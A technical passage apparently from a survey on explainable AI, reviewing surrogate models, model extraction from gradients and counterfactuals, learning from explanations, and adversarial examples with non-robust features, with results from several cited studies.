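In FRESH, the *new* classifier sees only the extracts, so they are a complete record of the document text it used. Jain and colleagues don't claim this about the model that scored the words, and they note that the scores need not reflect how that model reached its predictions. A good result therefore shows that the extracts are sufficient for the task, but not that they explain the scoring model. The scoring model has also read the whole document, so its choice of passage can still leak information. For example, it might pick the one sentence of praise from a mixed review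 that it classifies as positive.

The main results don't include a classifier trained on random passages, so they don't show how much the choice of words matters. Jain and colleagues did include random passages when they asked people to classify 100 documents from each of two datasets. For film reviews, people were right 84% of the time with random continuous passages, 92% with those from FRESH and 99% with passages that other people had selected. For MultiRC, the figures were 65%, 69% and 87%. A random passage that makes up nearly a third of a film review is usually enough to reveal the reviewer's opinion.

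## Rebuilding a model from rules or from many single-prediction explanations

A surrogate has to learn from typical inputs or extracts before it can classify anything, but a *transparent surrogate*, such as a small decision tree, is already a classifier and needs no retraining. One can measure its fidelity directly, but high fidelity doesn't guarantee that the surrogate has kept what made the target model worth using.

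### Fitting a tree to the target model

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a threshold. To fit one to a target model, one labels a set of inputs with the target model's predictions and then picks the questions one at a time. A common criterion is the *Gini impurity* of a group of inputs, where $p_c$ is the share that the target model assigns to class $c$:

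$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

The impurity is zero when the whole group gets the same class. If a loan model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, the impurity is $1 - 0.36 - 0.16 = 0.48$. An income threshold splits the applicants into two groups of 500, with 100 approvals in one and 500 in the other. Their impurities are 0.32 and 0, which average 0.16. An age threshold splits them into two groups of 500 with 350 and 250 approvals, for an average impurity of 0.46. The tree therefore splits on income first, and the search continues within each group.

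A tree with 31 nodes splits the data into 16 final groups, so a dataset of 178 wines leaves about 11 wines in each. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, avoid this shortage by generating new inputs. They fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data. At each node, they draw as many inputs as they need from the part of the distribution that reaches it, and label them with the target model. They prove that the result converges to the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. That tree may still be a poor copy of the target model if the limit on its size makes it too simple.

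The table shows F1 scores for trees with 31 nodes. (A random forest combines the votes of many trees.)

| Dataset and target model | Target model against true labels | Tree against true labels | Tree against target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Wine origin, random forest | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Wine origin, neural network | 0.795 | 0.755 | 0.913 |

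Trees fitted only to the original training inputs scored 0.945, 0.890 and 0.905 against the target models, so the generated inputs helped, though only a little in two of the three cases.

Small trees can expose serious faults. Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether a cancer would return within 24 months and deliberately left the time to recurrence among the features. All ten trees they extracted used this feature, though each had only seven nodes. But small trees can also omit weaker effects. Of the trees extracted from ten forests that predicted students' grades, seven used gender. In those seven forests, the average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. They also differed in the other three forests, by 0.11 to 0.32 points, so the absence of gender from a tree didn't mean that the forest ignored it.

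### Rules that depend on the network

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, extract rules from a network that sorts newsgroup posts into medicine, space, cryptography and electronics. For every post, they use gradients to find whether each word in it raises the output for the predicted class, recorded as $+1$, or lowers it, recorded as $-1$. Absent words get 0. After selecting 1,000 words, they run RIPPER, an algorithm that adds conditions to a rule to make it more accurate and then removes those that don't help on held-out examples. One resulting rule assigns a post to electronics if "circuit" has the value $+1$. It covers 32 posts, all correctly.

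The rules reach an average F1 score of 0.80 across the four classes when measured against the network's predictions. The network scores 0.82 against the true labels. Agreement is highest for space, at 0.90, and lowest for electronics and cryptography, at 0.75. Average precision is 0.95 and average recall is 0.69, so the rules usually match the network when they apply but miss almost a third of the posts that the network assigns to a class.

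The 0.80 is probably optimistic. Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and many settings, and kept the best rules for each class even though the scores had standard deviations of 10 to 18 points. The posts covered by the electronics rules also add up to almost exactly the size of the test set, which suggests that the team fitted and scored the rules on the same posts. They say they wanted the best description of this network and did not intend to transfer the rules to other tasks. But without separate test posts, it is unclear how well the rules would predict the network's output on new posts.

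A more basic problem is that the values $+1$ and $-1$ come from the network and depend on the class it predicts. "Circuit" would normally get $+1$ in a post that the network assigns to electronics and $-1$ in one it assigns to medicine. The condition therefore already contains information about the predicted class, like the masks that encode a label. Nobody can apply such a rule to a new post without running the network first.

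High agreement also doesn't identify a unique explanation. Sushil and colleagues compared the chosen rules with others that scored within 1% of them. Depending on the class, an average of only 50% to 79% of the rules matched exactly, but the rule sets classified 94% to 97% of the posts identically.

### Losing what made the network better

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asks whether a surrogate that closely imitates a network also keeps the network's advantage over simpler models. The networks predict numbers, so Eshbaugh uses $R^2$, the share of the variance in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear regression on the real data, then a linear surrogate on the network's outputs.

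| Dataset | Network against truth | Linear regression against truth | Surrogate against truth | Surrogate against network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, $y = x\sin x$ plus noise | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

On the synthetic data, low fidelity correctly shows that no straight line resembles the network. The insurance result is more worrying because the surrogate matches the network closely but predicts real costs worse than a regression fitted without the network.

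Some of this loss is unavoidable because the regression is already the best linear fit to the costs in its training data, so a linear surrogate can't be expected to beat it. The network's advantage over the regression is 9% of the variance in costs. The surrogate misses only 8% of the variance in the network's output, but that can be enough to lose almost the entire advantage.

The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. Let $y$ be the true costs, $f$ the network's predictions, and $P$ the operation that replaces a variable with its best linear fit. The regression is $Py$ and the surrogate is $Pf$, so they differ by $P(y-f)$, the linear part of the network's error. On the data used for fitting, the drop in $R^2$ equals the size of this linear part relative to the variance in costs, so it can't exceed the network's whole error, which is 0.13. A drop of 0.11 would mean that most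 of the network's error was linear, and that a linear correction would raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. Reasonable training is unlikely to leave that much linear error, so part of the drop probably comes from how the surrogate was fitted or tested. Eshbaugh's main conclusion doesn't depend on this drop.

A third experiment used California house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in this range and for the top tenth of incomes. However, its typical prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower for the top tenth. A surrogate can therefore be clearly worse than the network or somewhat better at the same level of fidelity.

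A surrogate classifier's fidelity to its target also determines its accuracy only within a range. If the target is 95% accurate, a surrogate with 92% fidelity can have any accuracy from 87% to 97%. A simple model trained directly on the data might do better, as the logistic regression on graph edges did on some datasets. Bastani and colleagues report an extreme example in which the target is a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree chose the same action as the program 86.8% of the time and earned a reward of 190, compared with the program's 200. A tree fitted only to the original training inputs agreed 83.8% of the time but earned just 35.6, presumably because a few wrong moves at critical moments can drop the pole.

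### Models assembled from local explanations

A tree fitted to a target model's predictions may still respond differently from the target when an input changes slightly. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tries to preserve the target's responses by building a transparent model from explanations of single predictions.

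A *contrastive explanation* compares an input with similar ones. For example, a bank's model rejects an applicant aged 27 with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. It would still reject the applicant if the debt were 20,000, but it would approve the loan if the salary were 70,000. These two comparisons suggest a condition, roughly "debt of at least 20,000 and salary below 70,000". The method adds outer limits so that the condition applies only to fairly similar applicants. It derives one such condition from every training example, records which conditions each example meets, and uses these yes-or-no results to train a decision tree with at most five levels.

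The table compares test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Target network | Tree trained on the original features | Tree trained on the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Survey | 99.68 | 99.2 | 97.68 |
| Credit Card | 69.4 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| Magic | 88.98 | 79.24 | 77.30 |
| Diabetes | 83 | 75.10 | 75 |
| Waveform | 85.8 | 75.92 | 75.48 |
| WDBC (breast cancer) | 96.1 | 93 | 93 |

The trees built from explanations score 2 to 12 points lower than the network, but at most 2 points lower than an ordinary tree. Most of the gap with the network therefore comes from replacing it with a small tree.

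In return, the trees reproduce the network's local behaviour somewhat better. Pedapati and colleagues count an input as consistent only if the tree agrees with the network on the input and also responds correctly to both comparisons. On Sky Survey, the share of consistent inputs rises from 31.08% with an ordinary tree to 48.84%. On Credit Card, it rises from 3.51% to 7.03%, so even the better tree is inconsistent on almost 93% of inputs.

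Pedapati and colleagues' method needs an explanation for every training example and then checks every example against all the conditions, although they say that they build their features without access to the original data. The explanations determine which features the tree can use, but the tree still learns from the training examples.

*ExplainReduce* needs far fewer explanations in the final model. Each local explanation is a small model, usually linear, that imitates the target model near one input. The procedure generates about 500 of these and selects a few. In one version, it repeatedly adds the local model that most reduces the average loss, computing each input's loss from the selected model that fits it best. This search achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible loss reduction for the chosen number of models.

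In tests on twelve datasets, about five local models were often as close to the target model as the full 500. For a random forest that distinguishes particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons, the procedure selected four logistic regressions. Each uses seven features and a constant, so together they contain only 32 numbers. Their main patterns agree with particle physics. For instance, wider jets are more likely to come from gluons.

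Besides those 32 numbers, a complete surrogate needs a way to tell which regression applies to which input. In the earlier example where the class is the product of two features, two local models are enough. If the first feature is $+1$, the class equals the second feature, and if it is $-1$, the class equals the negative of the second feature. Without these conditions, the two models contradict each other on every input. *ExplainReduce* gives each new input the local model assigned to the nearest training example, so the surrogate must also keep the training inputs.

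Local models also do not always do better than a single model. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than \$50,000 a year, a single linear model for all inputs had a lower test loss than even the full sets of local models.

### Why gradients can determine a model

The explanations above are approximations, and each one leaves something out. With exact explanations, a few may determine the whole model. The simplest case is a linear model

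$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b = \sum_j w_jx_j + b$$

The gradient of the output with respect to the input has components $\partial f/\partial x_j = w_j$. It equals $w$ at every input, so a single gradient explanation gives all the weights. One output value then gives the constant, $b = f(x) - w\cdot x$. If the gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(3,4)$ and the output there is 2, then $b = 2 - 7 = -5$.

The same works for logistic regression, whose output is a probability $p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$. By the chain rule, its gradient is $p(1-p)w$. If $p = 0.8$ and the gradient is $(0.48, 0.64)$, dividing by $p(1-p) = 0.16$ gives the weights $(3,4)$. The gradient of the predicted *class* would give no information about the weights, because a small enough change to most inputs doesn't change the class.

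Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extend the result to two-layer networks with $h$ hidden units and $d$ input features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0)$$

Each hidden unit has a weight vector $A_i$ and contributes only when $A_i\cdot x$ is positive. The theorem assumes that these vectors have length 1, no two lie along the same line, and all of them are linearly independent. Rescaling or merging units can satisfy the first two conditions. The third is a real restriction because it requires at least as many input features as hidden units. Under these conditions, $O(h\log h)$ queries, each returning the gradient or the output at a chosen input, are enough to recover exactly the same function with high probability.

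This is because such a network is linear within each region where the same units are active. At the border between two regions, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes by that unit's contribution. For $f(x) = 2\max(x_1,0) - \max(x_2,0)$, the gradient is $(2,-1)$ when both features are positive and $(0,-1)$ when only the second is positive. The difference, $(2,0)$, is the first unit's weight vector multiplied by its output weight.

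Milli and colleagues use a parameter count to argue that not many fewer queries would be enough. A network with $d$ features and $h$ hidden units has $dh + h$ parameters, and each gradient contains only $d$ numbers. With $d = 784$ and $h = 100$, the network has 78,500 parameters, so recovering them takes at least about 100 gradients or tens of thousands of single outputs.

They also trained several kinds of surrogates to match a target model's gradients and outputs. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy with ten queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when queries returned only outputs. Much of this difference arises because each gradient query returns more numbers. Ten gradients for 784-pixel images contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 lists of ten class probabilities contain 10,000.

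The advantage was smaller for larger networks. With gradients, VGG11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needed about ten times fewer queries to reach 75% accuracy, compared with at least a hundred times fewer for the small network. Gradients also helped very little when a ResNet-18 surrogate was trained to imitate a VGG11. All these results are for accuracy on true labels, so they don't show how often the surrogates repeated the target models' errors.

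### What counterfactuals reveal about the boundary

A *counterfactual explanation* is an input close to the original one that the target model assigns to a different class. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same application with a higher salary. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) studies how much such explanations reveal about a model. The original input and its counterfactual lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so the boundary must cross the line between them. An ordinary prediction gives only the class at one point, which may be far from any boundary.

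If the counterfactual is the nearest possible one, it also gives the boundary's direction, so a single exact counterfactual can determine an entire linear classifier. Suppose a linear classifier puts $(0,0)$ in one class, and the nearest point of the other class lies just beyond $(3,4)$. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 25$.

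Real counterfactuals are usually less precise. Many methods prefer to change only a few features, because that advice is more practical. In the same example, changing only the second feature gives a point just beyond $(0, 6.25)$. This locates one point on the boundary, but isn't enough to determine the boundary's slope. Other counterfactuals are far from the boundary. For one person in the Adult data, Aïvodji and colleagues show a counterfactual with a doctorate and a capital gain of 33,703. We can't tell from it how much smaller the gain could have been while still changing the prediction.

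Even so, many such pairs provide a good deal of information. With two classes, they also give the surrogate equally many examples of each, which ordinary queries often don't. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research up to August 2026, give the result on Adult as about 93% fidelity after 1,000 queries. (About three quarters of the people in this dataset earn \$50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower income would already give a fairly high figure.)

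### The state of research in 2026

The review covers 13 studies that use explanations to rebuild models. Some of the newer ones copy the model exactly. Counterfactuals that are optimal within their neighbourhood are enough to recover decision trees and random forests exactly, and a few exact counterfactuals are enough for a linear classifier. These guarantees depend on the kind of model and on the precision of the explanations. Adding noise to counterfactuals to protect privacy lowers the surrogate's agreement with the original model towards the level reached without counterfactuals.

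Deep networks remain much harder to copy. In one CIFAR-10 experiment that started without any real images, a surrogate reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries when it received gradients, compared with 20 million queries when it didn't. For a graph classifier trained on the molecular dataset NCI109, adding local explanations to the predictions raised the surrogate's fidelity by 11.59 points, but the gains varied between architectures and explanation methods.

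Less exact explanations can still help on simple tasks. Oksuz's earlier method uses the feature scores from LIME and SHAP, two common attribution methods, to choose informative inputs. The resulting copy closely matched a logistic regression for breast cancer after 100 queries. On images, individual pixel scores contained too little information to be useful.

Oksuz and colleagues warn that many studies change the surrogate's architecture or the choice of inputs when they add explanations. A proper comparison varies only the explanations and keeps everything else, including the number of queries, the same. They also point out that high fidelity on ordinary test data can hide missing branches of a tree, because few test inputs may reach them. The study that recovered trees therefore also tested its copies on inputs spread evenly over the input space.

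### Why a short class summary contains less

In the earlier example of zebras and horses, a surrogate trained on two patches of background had a fidelity of 85%. The target model's total is $20c + 5b$, where $c$ stands for the coat and $b$ for the background. A single gradient of this total, $(20, 5)$, would give an exact copy, even if it were computed at the savannah patch, because it includes how the total would change if a striped coat appeared.

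For a nonlinear model, each gradient or counterfactual describes only a small region, so a surrogate needs many of them. Choosing which inputs to explain during training allows more explanations to come from regions where the surrogate's predictions are still uncertain. In the experiments by Nian and colleagues, the ten graphs per class are fixed before training starts, so they can't be chosen in response to the surrogate's mistakes.

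Gradients and counterfactuals also describe the target model's outputs, including its errors. For the earlier model that treats every compound with chlorine as harmless, counterfactuals for those compounds would lie on the other side of this faulty boundary. A class-level summary could include such cases only if someone selected inputs near the boundary, and typical inputs tend to lie far from it.

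## Teaching a new model with explanations alongside examples

A summary that leaves out too much to train a surrogate by itself may still be useful alongside ordinary examples. A weaker test therefore trains the surrogate on both examples and explanations of the target model's decisions on them. It measures whether the surrogate imitates the target model better than with examples alone, or needs fewer examples to imitate it equally well. The target model is called the teacher and the surrogate the student, as in knowledge distillation.

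### Explanations in training but not in the test

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compare the test to university admissions. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes to predict the committee's decisions. If the committee also explained each outcome, the applicant should predict new decisions better, and the improvement measures how useful the explanations are. An explanation like "we received far too many applications" would not improve the applicant's predictions.

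The test needs two students. Both train on inputs with the teacher's predictions as labels, but only one also receives an explanation with each input. If $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_{S,D}$ the student without explanations and $f_{S,E}$ the student with them, the value of the explanations is

$$A(f_{S,E}, f_T) - A(f_{S,D}, f_T)$$

where $A$ is the student's fidelity to the teacher.

The student gets no explanations for the test inputs. In keep-and-retrain tests, the marks on a test input can encode the teacher's prediction, and a student can learn to read the prediction from them. Withholding explanations at test time prevents this, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also gives its student explanations for the unseen inputs.

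An "explanation" that listed all of the teacher's weights would get a perfect score. To address this loophole, Pruthi and colleagues allow only formats that people can read, such as marked words in a text, and include students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

### Converting a gain into examples saved

A gain in percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the student improves with more examples alone. An alternative measure is how many examples without explanations the student would have needed to reach the same fidelity. The numbers in this table are invented.

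| Training examples | Fidelity without explanations | Fidelity with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 88% | 89% | 1 point |

Without explanations, four times as many examples add 8 points, or about 4 points per doubling. If $n$ explained examples give a gain of $g$ points and each doubling is worth $s$ points, the equivalent number of unexplained examples is

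$$m = n \times 2^{g/s}$$

For 500 examples, this gives $500 \times 2^{4/4} = 1{,}000$, so the explanations save 500 examples. For 2,000, it gives $2{,}000 \times 2^{1/4} \approx 2{,}380$, so they save about 380. The gain in points falls by three quarters, but the saving falls by only about a quarter, because each additional point requires more examples when the training set is larger.

The second figure is less reliable because it extends the trend beyond the largest training set, and learning curves usually flatten. Even the first depends on the assumed curve, since a straight line between the two training set sizes would put 84% at 1,250 examples instead of 1,000. It is safer to train students without explanations at more sizes and measure how many examples they need to reach the same accuracy.

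### Gains from attribution methods

Pruthi and colleagues' main teacher is BERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which it does with 93.5% accuracy. They compare seven attribution methods: LIME, gradient norm, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, layer conductance, integrated gradients and attention (the weights the network gives to words as it combines them). Each method marks the same share of a review, the 10% of words it scores highest.

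The student can use the marks in two ways. The first adds a penalty to its training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}})$$

This penalty is small when the student's attention, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$, is spread over the marked words as in $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$. Suppose ten words of a 100-word review are marked, so each should get 10% of the attention. If the student gives each 2%, the KL term is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If it gives each 8%, the term falls to 0.22. The second way is to also train the student to predict which words are marked.

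The table shows the fidelity, in percent, of students that also use BERT. The first two columns of results are for students trained with the penalty, and the last two are for students trained with the additional task.

| Marked words | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Code for the label | 82.8 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
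| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Students trained on 1,000 reviews with attention marks do slightly better than students trained on 4,000 without marks, and those trained on 2,000 with marks do better than those trained on 8,000 without. Marks from integrated gradients help as much as doubling the data, while LIME's marks, used with the penalty, don't reduce the number of reviews needed. The code, which marks the first words of a positive review and the next few of a negative one, makes these students worse.

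On film reviews, attention marks produced their largest gain, 7 points, in a BiLSTM (an older kind of network) trained on 4,000 reviews with the additional task. Its fidelity rose from 71.1% to 78.1% with attention marks, but it also rose to 75.8% with random marks and to 77.4% with the code for the label. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a second task at all, whatever the marks show, which makes random marks the better control.

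The best explanation method depends partly on the student model. Integrated gradients, layer conductance and attention do well with most students, but the rankings of methods from different students and ways of using the explanations have an average correlation of only 0.52.

Explanations also help less as the number of training examples grows. On a question-answering task, the teacher's explanations added 7.9 points to the student's F1 score with 250 examples, 2.9 with 4,000 and none with 16,000. Given enough examples, a student can apparently identify the useful words without explanations.

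### Explanations optimised for a student

If a student's fidelity measures the quality of explanations, one can train the explainer to raise that fidelity. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues do this in *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), using explanations built from attention. Each of a transformer's many attention heads weights the input in its own way, and their explainer learns how much each head should count. For the small network that classifies film reviews, the explainer learns 48 numbers.

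The student takes one training step towards matching the teacher's predictions and explanations. The procedure then measures how well the updated student imitates the teacher on other inputs, without explanations, and adjusts the 48 numbers in the direction that would have improved that imitation. These two steps repeat throughout training, and the teacher doesn't change.

| Dataset and examples | No explanation | Average of all heads | Optimised heads |
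|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 | 81.72% | 83.00% | 91.48% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.84% | 90.08% | 92.84% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,250 | 81.16% | 82.53% | 83.09% |
| CIFAR-100, 9,000 | 85.20% | 85.92% | 85.96% |

On film reviews, a model trained on 500 examples with optimised explanations scored almost 7 points higher than one trained on 2,000 examples without explanations. The benefit is much smaller on images, and with 9,000 examples the optimisation adds only 0.04 points to a plain average of the heads. The gradient-based explanations tested on images gave no clear improvement at any training-set size.

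The student and the explainer train together, and the student is never reset, so the explanations suit that particular student at each stage of its learning, much like the synthetic images that depend on a student's current mistakes. These scores don't show that the finished explanations would help a new student, let alone one with a different architecture.

### Recent tests with language models

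*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) repeats the student test with three language models that answer questions about short passages. It also includes an easier version, in which GPT-5-mini reads an explanation of a model's answer to one question and immediately predicts that model's answer to another question about the same passage.

In the easier version, naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. But when a smaller student model trained on the explanations and then had to predict without them, only the step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. Each comparison between the two tests covers only three models and two related scores, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

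The two tests can give different results because a sentence from the passage may help answer the next question directly without teaching a student anything about the model. A capable judge may also not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass explanations.

### Explanations of the task itself

The explanations so far describe a trained model. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) instead study explanations of why an input has its label. These are extra data about the task, usually from people, and there is no teacher model to imitate. The results therefore concern how useful explanations are for learning the task, but they are still relevant to what a learner can get from an explanation.

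Hase and Bansal distinguish three roles for explanations, which can serve as *inputs* to a model, as *targets* it learns to produce, or as a *prior* that favours some models over others. Pruthi and colleagues use marks as targets in the additional task and as a prior in the attention penalty. Hase and Bansal use explanations as inputs. For each new example, their system retrieves explanations of similar training examples and processes them together with the new input, but it is never given an explanation of the new input itself.

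The experiment uses an artificial task in which each input is a sequence of 20 integers. The first integer is an index that stands for four other numbers, and the second is either 1 or 2. Index 962, for example, stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second integer is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If the second integer is 2, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 17s than 27s. The explanation for a sequence with this index is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). There are 500 indices, with ten training sequences for each.

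A network trained on these 5,000 sequences without explanations reaches about 62% accuracy. Training on 50,000 sequences raises accuracy to 87%, while adding retrieved explanations to the original 5,000 raises it to over 98%.

They suggest that explanations can help when all of the following hold:

1. The model can infer the hidden information better with the explanation than from the input alone.
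2. Some easily computed feature, like the index, links a new input to the right explanations.
3. An explanation of one input is relevant to others.
4. The classifier can learn how to interpret the explanations.
5. The classifier is already fairly good before the retrieval system starts to learn.
6. The retrieval system is already fairly good before the classifier starts to learn.

The second condition matters a great deal, since accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7% when Hase and Bansal removed the index from the inputs. The fourth is less intuitive. In one experiment, they shortened the explanation to the two numbers that decide the label, which a person would find clearer. Accuracy was only around 75%, probably because the network had trouble distinguishing those two integers from the row of integers before them.

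They found no improvement on real data. They tested e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and TACRED and SemEval, where the task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence. Adding explanations changed accuracy by −0.35 to +0.63 points across nine comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.28 points to accuracy.

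Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one condition fails on these datasets, but they can't say which. A shortage of explanations may be part of the reason for two of them. TACRED has 169 explanations for 68,124 training examples, and SemEval has 203 for 7,016. e-SNLI has no such shortage, with an explanation for every example, but one such as "Not all babies are blonde" is unlikely to help with many other sentences.

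### What a gain can show

An explanation can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs and still be useless without any examples. Suppose a class depends on two of 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the explanation names the two. Four examples, one for each combination of their values, are then enough to determine the rule. Without the explanation, the learner also has to identify the right pair among 499,500. Each label can at best halve the possibilities, so this takes at least 19 examples. With the explanation but no examples, ten different rules that use both features remain possible, and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them.

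Marking the words "poorly acted" in a film review directs a student's attention to them, but the student learns from the label that the review is negative. So a gain in this test isn't evidence that the explanations could replace the examples.

Explanations can also raise a student's fidelity without giving it information about the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues' teacher is right about 93.5% of reviews, so anything that makes a student better at judging reviews will usually raise its fidelity too. A student that judged every review correctly would agree with the teacher on 93.5% of them. One of their best students, trained with attention marks on 2,000 reviews, agreed on 95.2%. If the teacher is equally accurate on the student's test reviews, that student must have repeated at least a quarter of the teacher's errors. But students trained on 8,000 reviews without explanations also exceeded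 93.5%, so the teacher's labels alone can produce some of this copying.

Exchanging explanations between models separates the two sources more directly. When Hong and Roth gave their judge the reasoning of one Llama model, the judge's predictions improved by 24.0 points for that model's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore also applied to other models, and only the rest was specific to Llama.

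Whether explanations help also depends on the model that receives them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour and showed the explanations to five other models. This helped the weaker models predict the behaviour but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Human students

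Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on people. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups and showed each worker 40 film reviews with the teacher's predictions and marked words. The workers then guessed the teacher's predictions for 20 new, unmarked reviews. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, so a worker who judged every new review correctly would be expected to score about 50%.

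The workers averaged 75% with random marks, 69% with attention and 68% with LIME. With ten people per group, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the study can't show that attention marks are worse for people than random ones. But it gives no evidence that the best explanations for a BERT student are also the best for a person. Because every group had marks, it can't show whether marks help at all. An earlier study by Hase and Bansal, which taught people with 16 or 32 examples, found no significant differences between explanation methods either.

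Fernandes and colleagues asked three volunteers which of four image explanations came closest to how they would explain a similar decision. The optimised explanations ranked first, which is evidence that they look reasonable, but the volunteers didn't have to predict anything. Fernandes and colleagues also advise caution about judging explanations by students' scores alone.

People don't always learn well from other people's explanations either. In *CLUES* (2022), crowdworkers wrote explanations to teach others how to classify things. The best teachers often had near-perfect accuracy, but their students did significantly worse on many tasks.

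Optimising explanations for people presumably requires feedback from people. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022) uses such feedback to choose an explanation for each quiz question. But the players see the explanation while they decide, so a better score wouldn't show that they could predict the model's answers once the explanations were removed.

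## Why a model can learn from material people cannot read

An explanation that helps a student network may not help a person at all, as the film-review study suggested. In some extreme cases, experiments show that a new network can learn to classify from training data in which a person sees only wrong labels or meaningless numbers. A summary made of such material could pass a retraining test without explaining anything to its readers.

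### Images whose labels look wrong

A tiny change to an image can make a network assign it to a different class. Researchers call the result an *adversarial example*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned such images into a training set:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $f$ on the original images.
2. Choose a new class $t$ for each training image $x$.
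3. Change the image slightly so that $f$ assigns it to $t$.
4. Label the changed image $t$ and discard the old label.
5. Train a new network on the changed images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Step 3 looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\leq\varepsilon} L(f(x'),t)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ was 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each of the 3,072 values moves by about 0.009. A person still sees a cat, now with the label "dog".

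They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule, under which every cat might become a dog and every dog a horse. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. (Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.)

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
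| Changed images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible animals would label every ordinary cat a dog and score 0%.

Ilyas and colleagues explain the results by *non-robust features*. With two classes, $y = \pm 1$, a feature $g$ is useful if it correlates with the class, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted change to each image:

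$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition.

Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The values average 0.005 in one class and $-0.005$ in the other. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the sum of all pixels averages 15.4 or $-15.4$ with a standard deviation of 5.5, so its sign gives the right class 99.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 towards the other class almost always reverses the sign, and no viewer would notice a shift a tenth the size of the noise.

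A network can learn this way even if its starting weights and architecture differ from the original network's. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, which suggests that different networks learn similar non-robust features from ordinary data.

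### How general non-robust features are

Some adversarial examples don't help a new network classify ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained ten additional networks and searched for image changes that fooled the target network but not the other ten. The target network assigned about 99% of the altered images to the intended class. But new networks trained on these images, labeled with the intended class, classified at most 2.8% of ordinary images correctly, because they had learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels.

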